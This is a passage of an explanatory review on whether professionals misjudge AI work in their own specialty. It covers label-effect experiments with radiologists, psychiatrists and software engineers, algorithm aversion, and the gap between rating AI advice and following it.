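# Do professionals misjudge AI performance on tasks in their own specialty?

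## What would count as a professional misjudging AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft contracts, suggest diagnoses, write software and translate documents. Developers and researchers often ask professionals to grade AI work in their own field, so doctors grade the diagnoses and lawyers grade the contracts. Capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, use these grades. The evaluations are only as reliable as the professionals' judgment, and there is some reason to question that judgment when the work is in their own specialty.

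A common observation is that people find AI impressive except on the subject they know best. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, describes having to correct every draft an AI assistant produces on his own topics, then accepting without question a chatbot's choice of gluten-free flour for fish batter. The novelist Michael Crichton had noticed the same habit in newspaper readers, who see the errors in a story about their own field and then trust the next story. He called it Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The blogger Swizec, in *GeLLMan amnesia*, extends the idea to forecasts about work, writing that when people talk about the jobs AI will soon automate, it is "always somebody else's job".

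One reading of these anecdotes is that specialists see real faults, and everyone else overrates AI. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes, for example, a widely shared post announcing that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he already knew. He judged that the first item on the list was not an error, and that the AI's proposed correction relied on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid because they know it is uncertain. An outsider would be unlikely to notice these problems. Torrey knew that an AI had compiled the list, so we can't rule out prejudice, but other astronomers can check his objection.

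Outsiders may also overrate AI because they cannot check the substance of its answers and so judge them by the prose. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that people take fluent language as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. This works fairly well with human authors, but *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) points out that a language model's prose is polished whether the content is accurate or nonsense.

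The rival reading is that the specialists are the ones who are wrong. They may hold a machine to a stricter standard than a colleague, mistake their own habits for the correct way of doing things, or resent a system that undermines the skills and standing that define their profession (professional identity threat). King's anecdote offers some support for this reading too, since some of his corrections are to the draft's voice, and a draft isn't wrong just because it is in someone else's voice. Both readings could be true of the same person at the same time. Telling them apart takes experiments, and the right experiments depend on what "misjudging" means.

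### Three errors and how to detect them

A professional might rate the same work differently depending on whether it is labeled "AI" or "human". Researchers can detect this by giving everyone identical work and assigning the label at random. Any difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce must then come from the label.

A professional might also rate AI work higher or lower than its true quality. Researchers usually test for this with a blind comparison, in which specialists grade AI and human work side by side without being told which is which. The human work serves as a human baseline. Because it goes through the same rating process, its ratings show how harsh or erratic the raters are. Blind ratings are still opinions, so they need an outside check, such as a known correct diagnosis or a test of whether a program runs.

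Finally, a professional might wrongly predict what AI can do. Testing this requires recording the prediction and comparing it with a measured outcome, such as the share of a set of tasks that a system completes. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked tax advisors what share of the core tasks in four tax-related occupations machines could take over as of 2024. For every occupation, most advisors gave a lower figure than the Institute for Employment Research, a German research body, had published. The institute's figure is itself an expert assessment, so the gap shows that the two groups disagree. It would show that the advisors underestimated automation only if somebody had measured the share and found the institute to be right.

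These errors can occur separately. A lawyer could ignore labels and still miss the flaw in a clause, and a translator could grade today's output accurately and still be badly wrong about next year's. Much everyday talk about AI and expertise mixes up these kinds of judgment, as when someone cites faults in a chatbot's answer (a rating) as proof that their job is safe (a forecast).

### The label effect and the own-field penalty

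The designs divide according to what the researchers disclose. In a blind rating, they do not say whether a person or an AI made the work. In a disclosed rating they do say, truly or falsely. Disclosed ratings under two randomly assigned labels give the first quantity of interest:

Label effect = mean rating of a work labelled "AI" − mean rating of the same work labelled "human"

A negative number means that raters mark the work down when they think a machine made it.

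In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) ran an experiment of this type on ordinary readers. An AI model wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one of them, credited to an American fiction writer, to an AI system or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. With 254 readers, this 0.20-point difference could easily be chance. Readers had clearly noticed the label, since they guessed that the "human" story took about 148 minutes to write and the "AI" story about 6. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they could not say afterwards who the author was supposed to be, which is reasonable but makes the remaining groups slightly less than random.

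In their third group, stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37. Comparing the AI label with no label would therefore have shown a small bonus for AI in the same data, again within the range of chance, which is why the comparison in the formula matters. Some experiments do compare labelled and unlabelled articles, including *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). Its result is relevant to whether platforms should add labels, but it is not a label effect as defined here, because readers of an unlabelled text may assume anything about its author.

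A label effect also doesn't show whether AI work is good. If humans wrote every text in an experiment and half the texts carry a false "AI" label, the experiment isolates the effect of the label but contains no AI work to assess. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier research in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They showed participants AI-generated and real faces, each kind with a true label, a false label or none, so that they could estimate the effects of source and label separately. They recorded brain activity and gaze, but the same design would work for legal memos or X-ray reports.

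Even a large label effect among doctors would not show that doctors are defending their own territory, since people in general might react to the label in the same way. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small but not nothing. To isolate what is peculiar to specialists one has to subtract the outsiders' reaction:

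Own-field penalty = specialists' label effect − outsiders' label effect

Suppose tax lawyers and engineers rate the same tax law memo from 1 to 10, and half of each group sees each label. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Raters | Memo labelled "human" | Memo labelled "AI" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lawyers | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Engineers | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The own-field penalty is −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6, which means the label lowers the lawyers' rating of the memo by 0.6 points more than it lowers the engineers' rating. The lawyers also rate the memo lower whatever its label. The calculation rightly leaves out this difference, because the lawyers may have spotted a mistake that the engineers could not see. The common observation that experts are less impressed than other people is therefore compatible with an own-field penalty of zero.

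Suppose also that independent checkers go through the memo line by line and conclude that it deserves a 6. Then the lawyers who thought an AI wrote it were right, and those who thought a colleague wrote it rated it one point too high. A label effect shows that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. A negative label effect may therefore reflect leniency towards humans just as easily as unfairness to AI.

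To show an own-field penalty, a study needs outsiders who are otherwise similar to the specialists. If they aren't, age, sex or familiarity with computers may account for the difference between the groups. That difference also needs its own statistical test, because the label effect can be significant among specialists and not among outsiders even when the two effects are too close to tell apart.

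### What a blind rating can and cannot establish

If specialists give AI work low marks without knowing its source, the simplest explanation is that the work is poor. Specialists do look for substantive errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that researchers who examined AI answers in their own fields concentrated on numbers, tables, figures and mathematics, and that one of them caught an answer that failed to recognise that two states were mutually exclusive. The raters may also be severe with everybody, so their marks for AI work should be compared with their marks for human work. If AI work averages 5 out of 10, the difference is negligible if human work averages 5.1 but large if it averages 8.

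Blinding is imperfect because raters can still guess whether AI produced the work. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a study of documents specifying what software must do, raters gave an average of 7.38 to work they thought was AI-made and 8.52 to work they thought was human, whether or not they had guessed correctly. Believing that a document was AI-made may have lowered its score, or raters may have disliked the document first and then assumed that AI wrote it. The averages alone are not enough to tell which happened.

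A high rating doesn't prove quality either, since raters can miss faults in anything that reads well. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Radiologists rated the wrong advice about a point lower than the right advice. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who read such X-rays often but have less training in it, rated it only 0.4 of a point lower. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians never reached the correct diagnosis. The ratings were not blind, since the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, but wrong advice misled physicians under either label. The researchers could detect these errors only because they already knew the correct diagnoses.

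### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists studied reactions to machine judgment long before chatbots. They usually use the term algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgment to a machine's even when the machine's is as good or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. It asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their course and career, and then to stake a bonus on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though most of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. Choosing the human was a mistake because the true outcomes were known and the choice cost participants money, whereas a low rating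 of a poem can't be checked in this way.

However, the participants were students and online workers, and the finding concerns how people react after seeing an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in *Algorithm appreciation* that later authors have often cited the finding as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. In most of their own experiments, lay people gave more weight to numerical advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

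Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, and suggested that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm might replace. The evidence was thin because they were comparing separate studies. Logg and colleagues tested this directly and found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was virtually the same in both groups, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. Reluctance to use an algorithm may therefore come at least partly from overconfidence in one's own judgment.

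In their last experiment, 70 professionals who worked in US national security and 301 lay people made four estimates, two of them about geopolitics, and could revise each one after seeing advice labelled as human or algorithmic. The professionals used the algorithmic advice less than the lay people did, and their forecasts with that advice were less accurate. However, the accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. The groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay people.

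The experts heavily discounted advice whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human, while lay people favoured the algorithm. If the own-field penalty is calculated from the weight people gave the advice instead of from ratings, it is negative here, and much of it comes from the lay people's preference for algorithms. Such a penalty is not evidence that specialists are prejudiced against algorithms, so the label effects for the two groups have to be reported separately, along with the difference between them.

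## Do doctors rate advice lower when told it came from AI?

In two of three randomised experiments that labelled identical advice as coming from either AI or a human, doctors rated it lower under the AI label. In the third, which reused the X-rays from one of the others, the label made no detectable difference to their ratings. Medicine is a good field for studying this effect because doctors often act on second opinions and researchers can choose cases with known answers.

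### Eight chest X-rays and two labels

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada for an online experiment. Each participant reviewed eight patients, seeing a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice consisting of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning system, and told the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both advisers as having a record on par with experts in the field. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two.

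After each case, participants answered four questions about the advice on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers. Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.15. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, with a standard error of 0.16, so that gap could be chance. The radiologists' gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the spread of ratings that the team later published, which is roughly twice the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found among consumers. The radiologists' gap was about as large for correct advice as for wrong advice.

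It is less clear whether the radiologists thought less of the advice or of the adviser. Two of the questions asked whether they agreed with the findings and found them useful. The other two asked how much they trusted the adviser and whether they would consult it in future. A radiologist could agree with a finding and still be reluctant to consult an unfamiliar AI again. Participants tended to answer all four questions alike, so the lower ratings probably don't come only from the questions about the adviser, but an average of the four answers can't confirm that. And since nobody saw the advice without a label, the radiologists may have rated a colleague's advice generously rather than the AI's harshly.

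### Are radiologists more biased than other doctors?

Gaube and colleagues concluded that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. A follow-up paper, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), cited this result as part of the evidence that people with high expertise in a task are more inclined to devalue AI advice about it. If that is right, the 2021 experiment found that doctors mark AI advice down more in their own field. However, the researchers had planned to analyse the radiologists and the other doctors separately, and they reported no test of the difference between the two groups.

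The published numbers allow a rough one:

Own-field penalty = −0.53 − (−0.22) = −0.31

Standard error ≈ √(0.15² + 0.16²) = √0.0481 ≈ 0.22

Ratio ≈ 0.31 / 0.22 ≈ 1.4

The second line combines the uncertainty of the two estimates, which are independent because they come from different people. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is only 1.4 times. If both groups reacted to the label in the same way, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.12, so the data are compatible with a substantial own-field penalty or none.

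This calculation is approximate because it uses rounded coefficients from two separate statistical models, each with its own adjustments for factors such as experience and attitude to AI. The team made the data public, so anyone could run the exact test. But the sample would still be too small, since reliably detecting a gap of 0.31 would take roughly four times as many physicians.

Internal and emergency physicians are also an imperfect comparison group, because they belong to the same profession as radiologists and often read chest X-rays themselves. They would normally defer to a specialist like Dr. Johnson, the name on the human-labelled advice, whom radiologists would see as a peer. This may have made them favour the human label more than true outsiders would have, in which case the experiment understates any own-field penalty.

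People without medical training can also favour advice credited to a doctor over advice credited to AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), 46 lay people judged whether X-rays showed a fracture, with advice labelled as coming from either AI or trained radiologists. They agreed less often with the AI-labelled advice on the difficult images. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, randomly labelled written answers to medical questions as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The 100 lay readers mostly ignored the labels, but they trusted the more accurate AI-written answers more when the label credited a doctor. Neither experiment compared lay people with specialists.

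### When the advice is always right

The 2023 paper describes a second experiment with the same patients, 106 radiologists, and 117 internal and emergency physicians. The labels were the same as in the first experiment, but all the advice was correct. The researchers also added arrows pointing to the abnormality on the X-rays of half the patients, to test whether a visual explanation would help. They left two of the eight patients out of the analysis, one of whom was healthy and so had no abnormality to point to.

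In the second experiment, the label effect on ratings almost disappeared. It was +0.02 points among the radiologists and −0.04 among the other physicians, and neither figure was close to statistical significance. The researchers recruited fewer physicians than planned, which made a real effect easier to miss. But in their model of both groups together, the 95% confidence interval for the label effect on advice without arrows runs from −0.19 to +0.25. The average effect across both groups in 2021, about −0.38, is well outside that range. The two experiments therefore seem to disagree, although the second could have missed a small penalty.

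In the abstract, the researchers write that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but their model shows no significant difference. In the discussion, they conclude that they found no convincing evidence of either aversion to algorithms or a preference for them. The first experiment found a penalty for AI advice and the second found no significant difference, but someone who read only the two abstracts might think that radiologists had gone from disliking AI advice to preferring it.

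Gaube and colleagues suggest that the penalty disappeared because the second group never saw CHEST-AI make a mistake. To test this idea they compared the average ratings of the only type of advice that both experiments used, which was correct advice without arrows:

| Label | 2021 experiment (some other advice wrong) | 2023 experiment (all advice correct) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Human | 5.28 | 5.26 |

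Ratings of the supposed radiologist hardly changed between the experiments, while ratings of the supposed AI were 0.32 points lower among the physicians who also received some wrong advice. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err, and suggests that doctors forgive a human expert's mistakes more readily.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison is between different people, two years apart, and the second sample had more years of practice on average. The first experiment could test the explanation better. Each physician saw the cases in random order, so if it is right, ratings of CHEST-AI's correct advice should have fallen after its first error, and ratings of Dr. Johnson's should have fallen less.

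If errors are the cause, they might also explain why the other physicians showed a smaller penalty in 2021. An error can only damage a doctor's opinion of an adviser if the doctor notices it, and those physicians marked wrong advice down far less than the radiologists did. The radiologists may have thought less of the AI simply because they caught it making mistakes. Their greater skill would then produce what looks like an own-field penalty, without any resentment of the machine. (The radiologists' penalty also remained after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each physician identified with the profession.)

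In the second experiment, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis on a seven-point scale after AI-labelled advice, while the other physicians' confidence hardly changed. The researchers speculate that radiologists expect an AI to examine the image differently, so its agreement is more reassuring than a colleague's. This result is tentative, because the label's effect on confidence just missed significance (p = 0.056) in the model that combined both groups and allowed for repeated ratings by the same person.

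### Psychiatrists and the same case notes

The AI label lowered ratings more clearly among psychiatrists. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) recruited 83 psychiatrists, mostly from one large Canadian hospital; 58% were residents (doctors still in specialist training). They read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety, each with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told 42 of them, chosen at random, that AI had generated the summaries and recommendations, and told the other 41 that the patient's own psychiatrist had written the same text.

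Some of the advice was deliberately bad. One summary left out the patient's side effects and the main sources of stress in her life, and one recommendation was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working.

The AI label lowered ratings, although the researchers had expected it to raise them. On a five-point scale, summaries averaged 3.48 when participants thought a psychiatrist had written them and 3.07 when they thought AI had. This difference of about 0.4 points was similar for good and bad summaries. Correct recommendations averaged 3.61 under the psychiatrist label and 3.13 under the AI label, a difference of about 0.5. Incorrect recommendations averaged 1.86 and 1.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

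The study doesn't establish that the bias disappeared when the recommendation was wrong. The label's effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.079), so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between radiologists and other physicians. Ratings of the incorrect recommendations were also already close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a penalty.

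The penalty for the AI label was largest when psychiatrists rated how useful a summary was, how much they agreed with a recommendation and how confident they would feel relying on either. It was smaller when they rated a summary's accuracy, and not significant when they rated whether the summary included the important information from the full note.

Maslej and colleagues attribute this pattern to mental shortcuts. To judge whether a summary is accurate or complete, a psychiatrist has to compare it with the original note, so the label has little effect on the rating. Psychiatrists can rate usefulness or confidence without rereading the note, so their general impression of AI can influence those ratings. An incorrect recommendation might also prompt a closer look, because departures from familiar treatment guidelines stand out.

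Doctors who gave a summary extra credit when told a human wrote it weren't necessarily being lazy or prejudiced. The supposed author was the patient's treating psychiatrist, who would have met her and might know things that never reached the notes. That might be a reason to rely more on the summary, though it doesn't affect whether the summary matches a note. Either explanation would produce a smaller penalty on the questions that participants could check. The analysis of individual questions was also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences between questions may be chance.

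Another possibility is that the psychiatrists were being polite about a colleague. The researchers reasoned that residents would feel the most pressure to be polite, but found no sign that the label affected residents more than senior doctors. The experiment also can't show whether doctors rate AI lower in their own field than in others, because all the participants were psychiatrists.

### Does the pattern still hold?

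Physicians in both X-ray experiments judged a fictional diagnostic system, and most of the psychiatrists had little or no familiarity with AI methods. Doctors may react differently now, but the newer studies are poorly suited to showing whether they do.

In a 2024 comparison by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated AI-written medical answers far below doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source saw no significant difference. For accuracy ratings, the probability of the first result arising by chance was less than one in a billion. That probability is so small because there were 150 answers of each type, and it shows that these three physicians consistently preferred the doctors' answers. Three raters are too few to show much about whether other physicians would do the same. The researchers also did not assign physicians to the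 two conditions at random, so the study is weak evidence that these three would have rated the AI answers higher if they hadn't known the source.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put real clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers. They then rated AI answers to new dilemmas without knowing whether the answers came from a person or an AI. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. However, in the first stage the physicians typed the questions themselves and could ask up to ten per dilemma, whereas researchers did this for them in the second. The extra control in the first stage may have raised those ratings and offset a penalty for AI. The researchers calculated that a comparison of 25 pairs could reliably detect only a difference of about half a point, roughly the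 size of the radiologists' penalty in 2021.

*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment, but it measured opinions of a doctor rather than of advice. The 276 practising clinicians read about a physician making a decision. Their average rating of the physician's clinical skill was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 3.79 when AI was the main tool for the decision and 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify it. The drop for relying on AI is far larger than any label effect on advice described above. It is also easier to defend, because clinicians learn something real about how a doctor works when they read that the doctor hands the main decision to a machine. The smaller drop for verification is harder to justify that way, since checking one's conclusion is usually good practice.

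Other recent studies address different questions. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, a registered field experiment, randomly assigns physicians to simulated patients who mention an AI's diagnosis, a recommendation from a friend of a friend, or neither. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations, half of them with serious errors, to test whether prompts about its accuracy would make them more careful. None of these studies gives clinicians the same advice under an AI label and a human label, so it is unknown whether the penalty has persisted through several years of better systems and daily use.

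### Rating advice and following it

In the 2021 experiment, the radiologists who rated CHEST-AI's advice lower did not clearly rely on it any less. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group of physicians. Accuracy alone can hide a change in reliance, because following advice more closely helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out. But Gaube and colleagues also tested whether the label's effect depended on the quality of the advice, and found no reliable sign that it did. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

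Their diagnoses did depend on whether the advice was right. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. Every physician received two pieces of wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. The rest must have accepted one and rejected the other, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice overall and the other physicians about 62%.

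The advice may not have caused every mistake, because the experiment had no group that diagnosed the patients unaided, and some of the X-rays contained abnormalities that doctors are known to miss. True accuracy may also have been lower than reported, because the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician then proposed another wrong one. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the team's plain-language summary, emphasises the danger of relying too much on advice from either source. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the claim about biased specialists.

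To explain the gap between ratings and behaviour, Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or that participants gave the ratings they thought they were supposed to give. Another possible explanation is that doctors think about the adviser when rating advice but focus on the patient when making a diagnosis. By then they have already read a plausible answer, which can influence where they look on the X-ray whatever they think of its author.

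In the 2023 experiment, physicians if anything followed advice more often when it was labelled as coming from AI. All the advice was correct, so diagnostic accuracy measured how often they accepted it. For advice without arrows, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of acceptance in the combined model, although the difference was not significant in either group separately. Yet the same physicians rated the two advisers almost identically. Maslej and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists found incorrect AI recommendations less useful than correct ones, but still chose worse antidepressants after seeing the incorrect ones.

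More recent experiments also find that doctors follow wrong advice from AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes one in which researchers altered some of an AI's output without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the false advice in 65 of 180 cases when it appeared before their own reading, and in 61 of 180 when it appeared afterwards. The second result is more worrying because they had already formed their own view.

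Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a better chance to discover the error themselves. The 105 participants in their first experiment decided whether to treat each of 60 fictional patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as either highly or barely responsive to a new drug. The classification was meaningless, because 70% of patients in both categories recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, but they still treated 89% of the supposedly responsive patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards judged the drug more effective in the first category. Neither their general attitude to AI nor how reliable they considered this system predicted how often they gave the drug. The experiment didn't include a version with the classifications attributed to a person, so the doctors may have trusted any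 official-looking classification just as much.

Doctors can also err by ignoring correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases when checking for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust the AI. The study had no human adviser for comparison, and experts may be just as reluctant to trust colleagues.

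Breast screening in Sweden offers a comparison between AI and human advice on real patients. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 2025 analysis by Karin Dembrower's team at the Karolinska Institute, which covered nearly 55,000 women. When a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by only the AI.

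The 22% overstates the AI's advantage, because a panel that recalls very few women will tend to pick the most suspicious images. The number of cancers found per flagged woman is a fairer measure. Multiplying the recall rate by the cancer rate gives about 0.5% for a single radiologist's flags and 1.0% for the AI's. The AI's flags led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag, even though the panel acted on them only a third as often. The radiologists may have distrusted the software, but the researchers point out that it may also detect signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. If so, the panel was declining to act on something it could not confirm. Counting the cancers the panel missed would require longer follow-up of the women it did not recall.

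## Do programmers and consultants mark down work when AI use is disclosed?

The evidence is mixed, but disclosing AI use more clearly lowers opinions of the worker than ratings of the work. At a Chinese technology company, engineers thought less of a colleague who had used AI but rated the code about the same. At Microsoft, a note saying that AI had helped write the code made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the programmer. Managers at a consulting firm rated research briefs higher when they knew how junior analysts had produced them, whether or not the analysts had used AI.

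In the experiments with X-rays and psychiatric notes, advice was attributed to either a human or a machine. In office work, people more often disclose that AI helped them, and they remain responsible for the result, so a reviewer judges both the work and the person. A reviewer could reasonably be less impressed by an author who used AI, even when the code is identical, because code that AI partly wrote is weaker evidence of its author's skill.

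### Marking down the engineer

A large technology company had installed an AI coding assistant on every work device, but only 41% of nearly 29,000 engineers used it even once in 2024. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied the company and proposed in their working paper, *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (2025), that engineers avoided the assistant because they were afraid of looking incompetent.

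To test whether the fear of being judged for using AI was justified, researchers showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. They told each engineer that either a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI assistance. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the programmer's competence at an average of 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it. That is a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations of the ratings (*d* = −0.31). Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, highlight the 9% figure in their summary of the experiment. Ratings of the code itself differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance.

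Some of the drop in perceived competence may be fair, because reviewers credited the engineer with only about 35% to 40% of the AI-assisted work, and someone who did less of the work has demonstrated less skill. The size of the drop is harder to defend, because it was 0.83 points for female engineers and 0.41 for male engineers. Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men's ratings did not fall at all, but by these figures they fell about half as much as women's. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two drops is about 1.7 times its standard error, so the evidence of a larger penalty for women is suggestive but not conclusive.

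There is stronger evidence that reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves penalised its use more than adopters did. The effect (*d*) was −0.46 among non-adopters and −0.02 among adopters. These figures and the overall average imply that about a third of the reviewers were adopters. With groups of that size, the difference is more than three times its standard error. However, the adopters' result is too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty among them as well.

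Hujber reports in *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence may be behind the slow adoption of AI* that the researchers suggest companies assess the quality of work instead of perceived competence. The researchers' data support this advice, since the reviewers who thought less of the engineer did not think significantly less of the code.

### Four pieces of code at Microsoft

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, looked for the same penalty among engineers who use AI routinely. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four short pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three pieces came from earlier research and contained deliberate bugs. The fourth was an AI-generated tic-tac-toe program with no deliberate bugs, and leaving it out did not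 change the main results.

The researchers invented four authors with gender-neutral names, two junior (Level 1 Engineer) and two senior (Principal Engineer). For each reviewer, they randomly assigned a piece of code to each author and picked one author at each level to be presented as having used AI. The only sign of AI use was a sentence in the commit message, the short note that programmers attach to a change. That sentence read either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code."

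Reviewers rated the code's quality, readability and security, as well as the author's ability and traits such as laziness. Butler and colleagues combined these ratings into overall scores measured roughly in standard deviations. Disclosing AI use changed the author's perceived competence by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). It also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, how lazy the author seemed, whether the reviewer would recommend hiring the author, or the number of comments.

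The author's job title did affect reviewers' ratings. They rated a junior author 0.178 lower on competence than a senior one, and rated the code 0.148 lower. They also considered the same code less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. The title did not affect hiring recommendations or the number of comments.

The seniority result shows that the experiment could detect a fairly small bias. It doesn't show that engineers care about job titles and are indifferent to AI use, because the researchers drew far more attention to titles. The author's job title appeared at the top of the page, beside their name and photo, and reviewers had to state the author's level after each review, just before the ratings. The researchers didn't ask them whether the author had used AI.

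When reviewers were asked about the author's level, only 48% of their answers matched the job title on the page. Butler and colleagues suspect that many reviewers thought they were being asked how senior the author seemed from the code. Either way, reviewers had to think about seniority just before they rated the work, which may have exaggerated seniority's effect on the ratings.

### When the label credits a machine

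In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) asked people in a brain scanner to accept or reject 60 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers had written all of the changes, but the researchers credited a third to men, a third to women and a third to machines, meaning automated tools for repairing bugs. Two groups saw the same changes under different labels, and each participant had 25 seconds per change.

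The participants whom Butler and colleagues describe as software engineers were 37 computer science students at the University of Michigan, 26 of them undergraduates. They accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as machine-made, 79.7% of those credited to men and 84.4% of those credited to women. The three rates differed significantly overall, but the gap between the machine and male labels was only 1.7 percentage points, less than its standard error of about 2.4 points. Most of the apparent penalty for machines comes from the high acceptance rate for women.

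Participants expressed a clearer preference when asked to compare the two kinds of change, with 23 comments describing the machine's changes as worse and 8 describing them as better, although no machine had written any of the changes. Butler and colleagues report this roughly three-to-one ratio as a bias against machines three times the size of the gender bias, but it compares unfavourable comments about machines with favourable ones. The question also invited participants to look for a difference. Bug-repair tools in 2020 were much weaker than today's coding systems, so students who expected poor code from a machine may have been right about machines in general, even if they were wrong about these changes.

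Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a more modern and conspicuous machine label. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals from 20 organisations as they reviewed four files. Humans had written all the code, but a highlighted notice credited some passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the date and the prompt it had supposedly followed. The researchers told participants that company rules required this notice on all AI-generated code, so participants had reason to assume that a human had written everything else.

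Participants looked at a passage for longer when it carried the notice. The difference was negligible for simple code but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Judging by how far their eyes jumped between points, they did not read passages with the notice in finer detail. Most participants (20 of 32) said they used the same approach and criteria for all the code.

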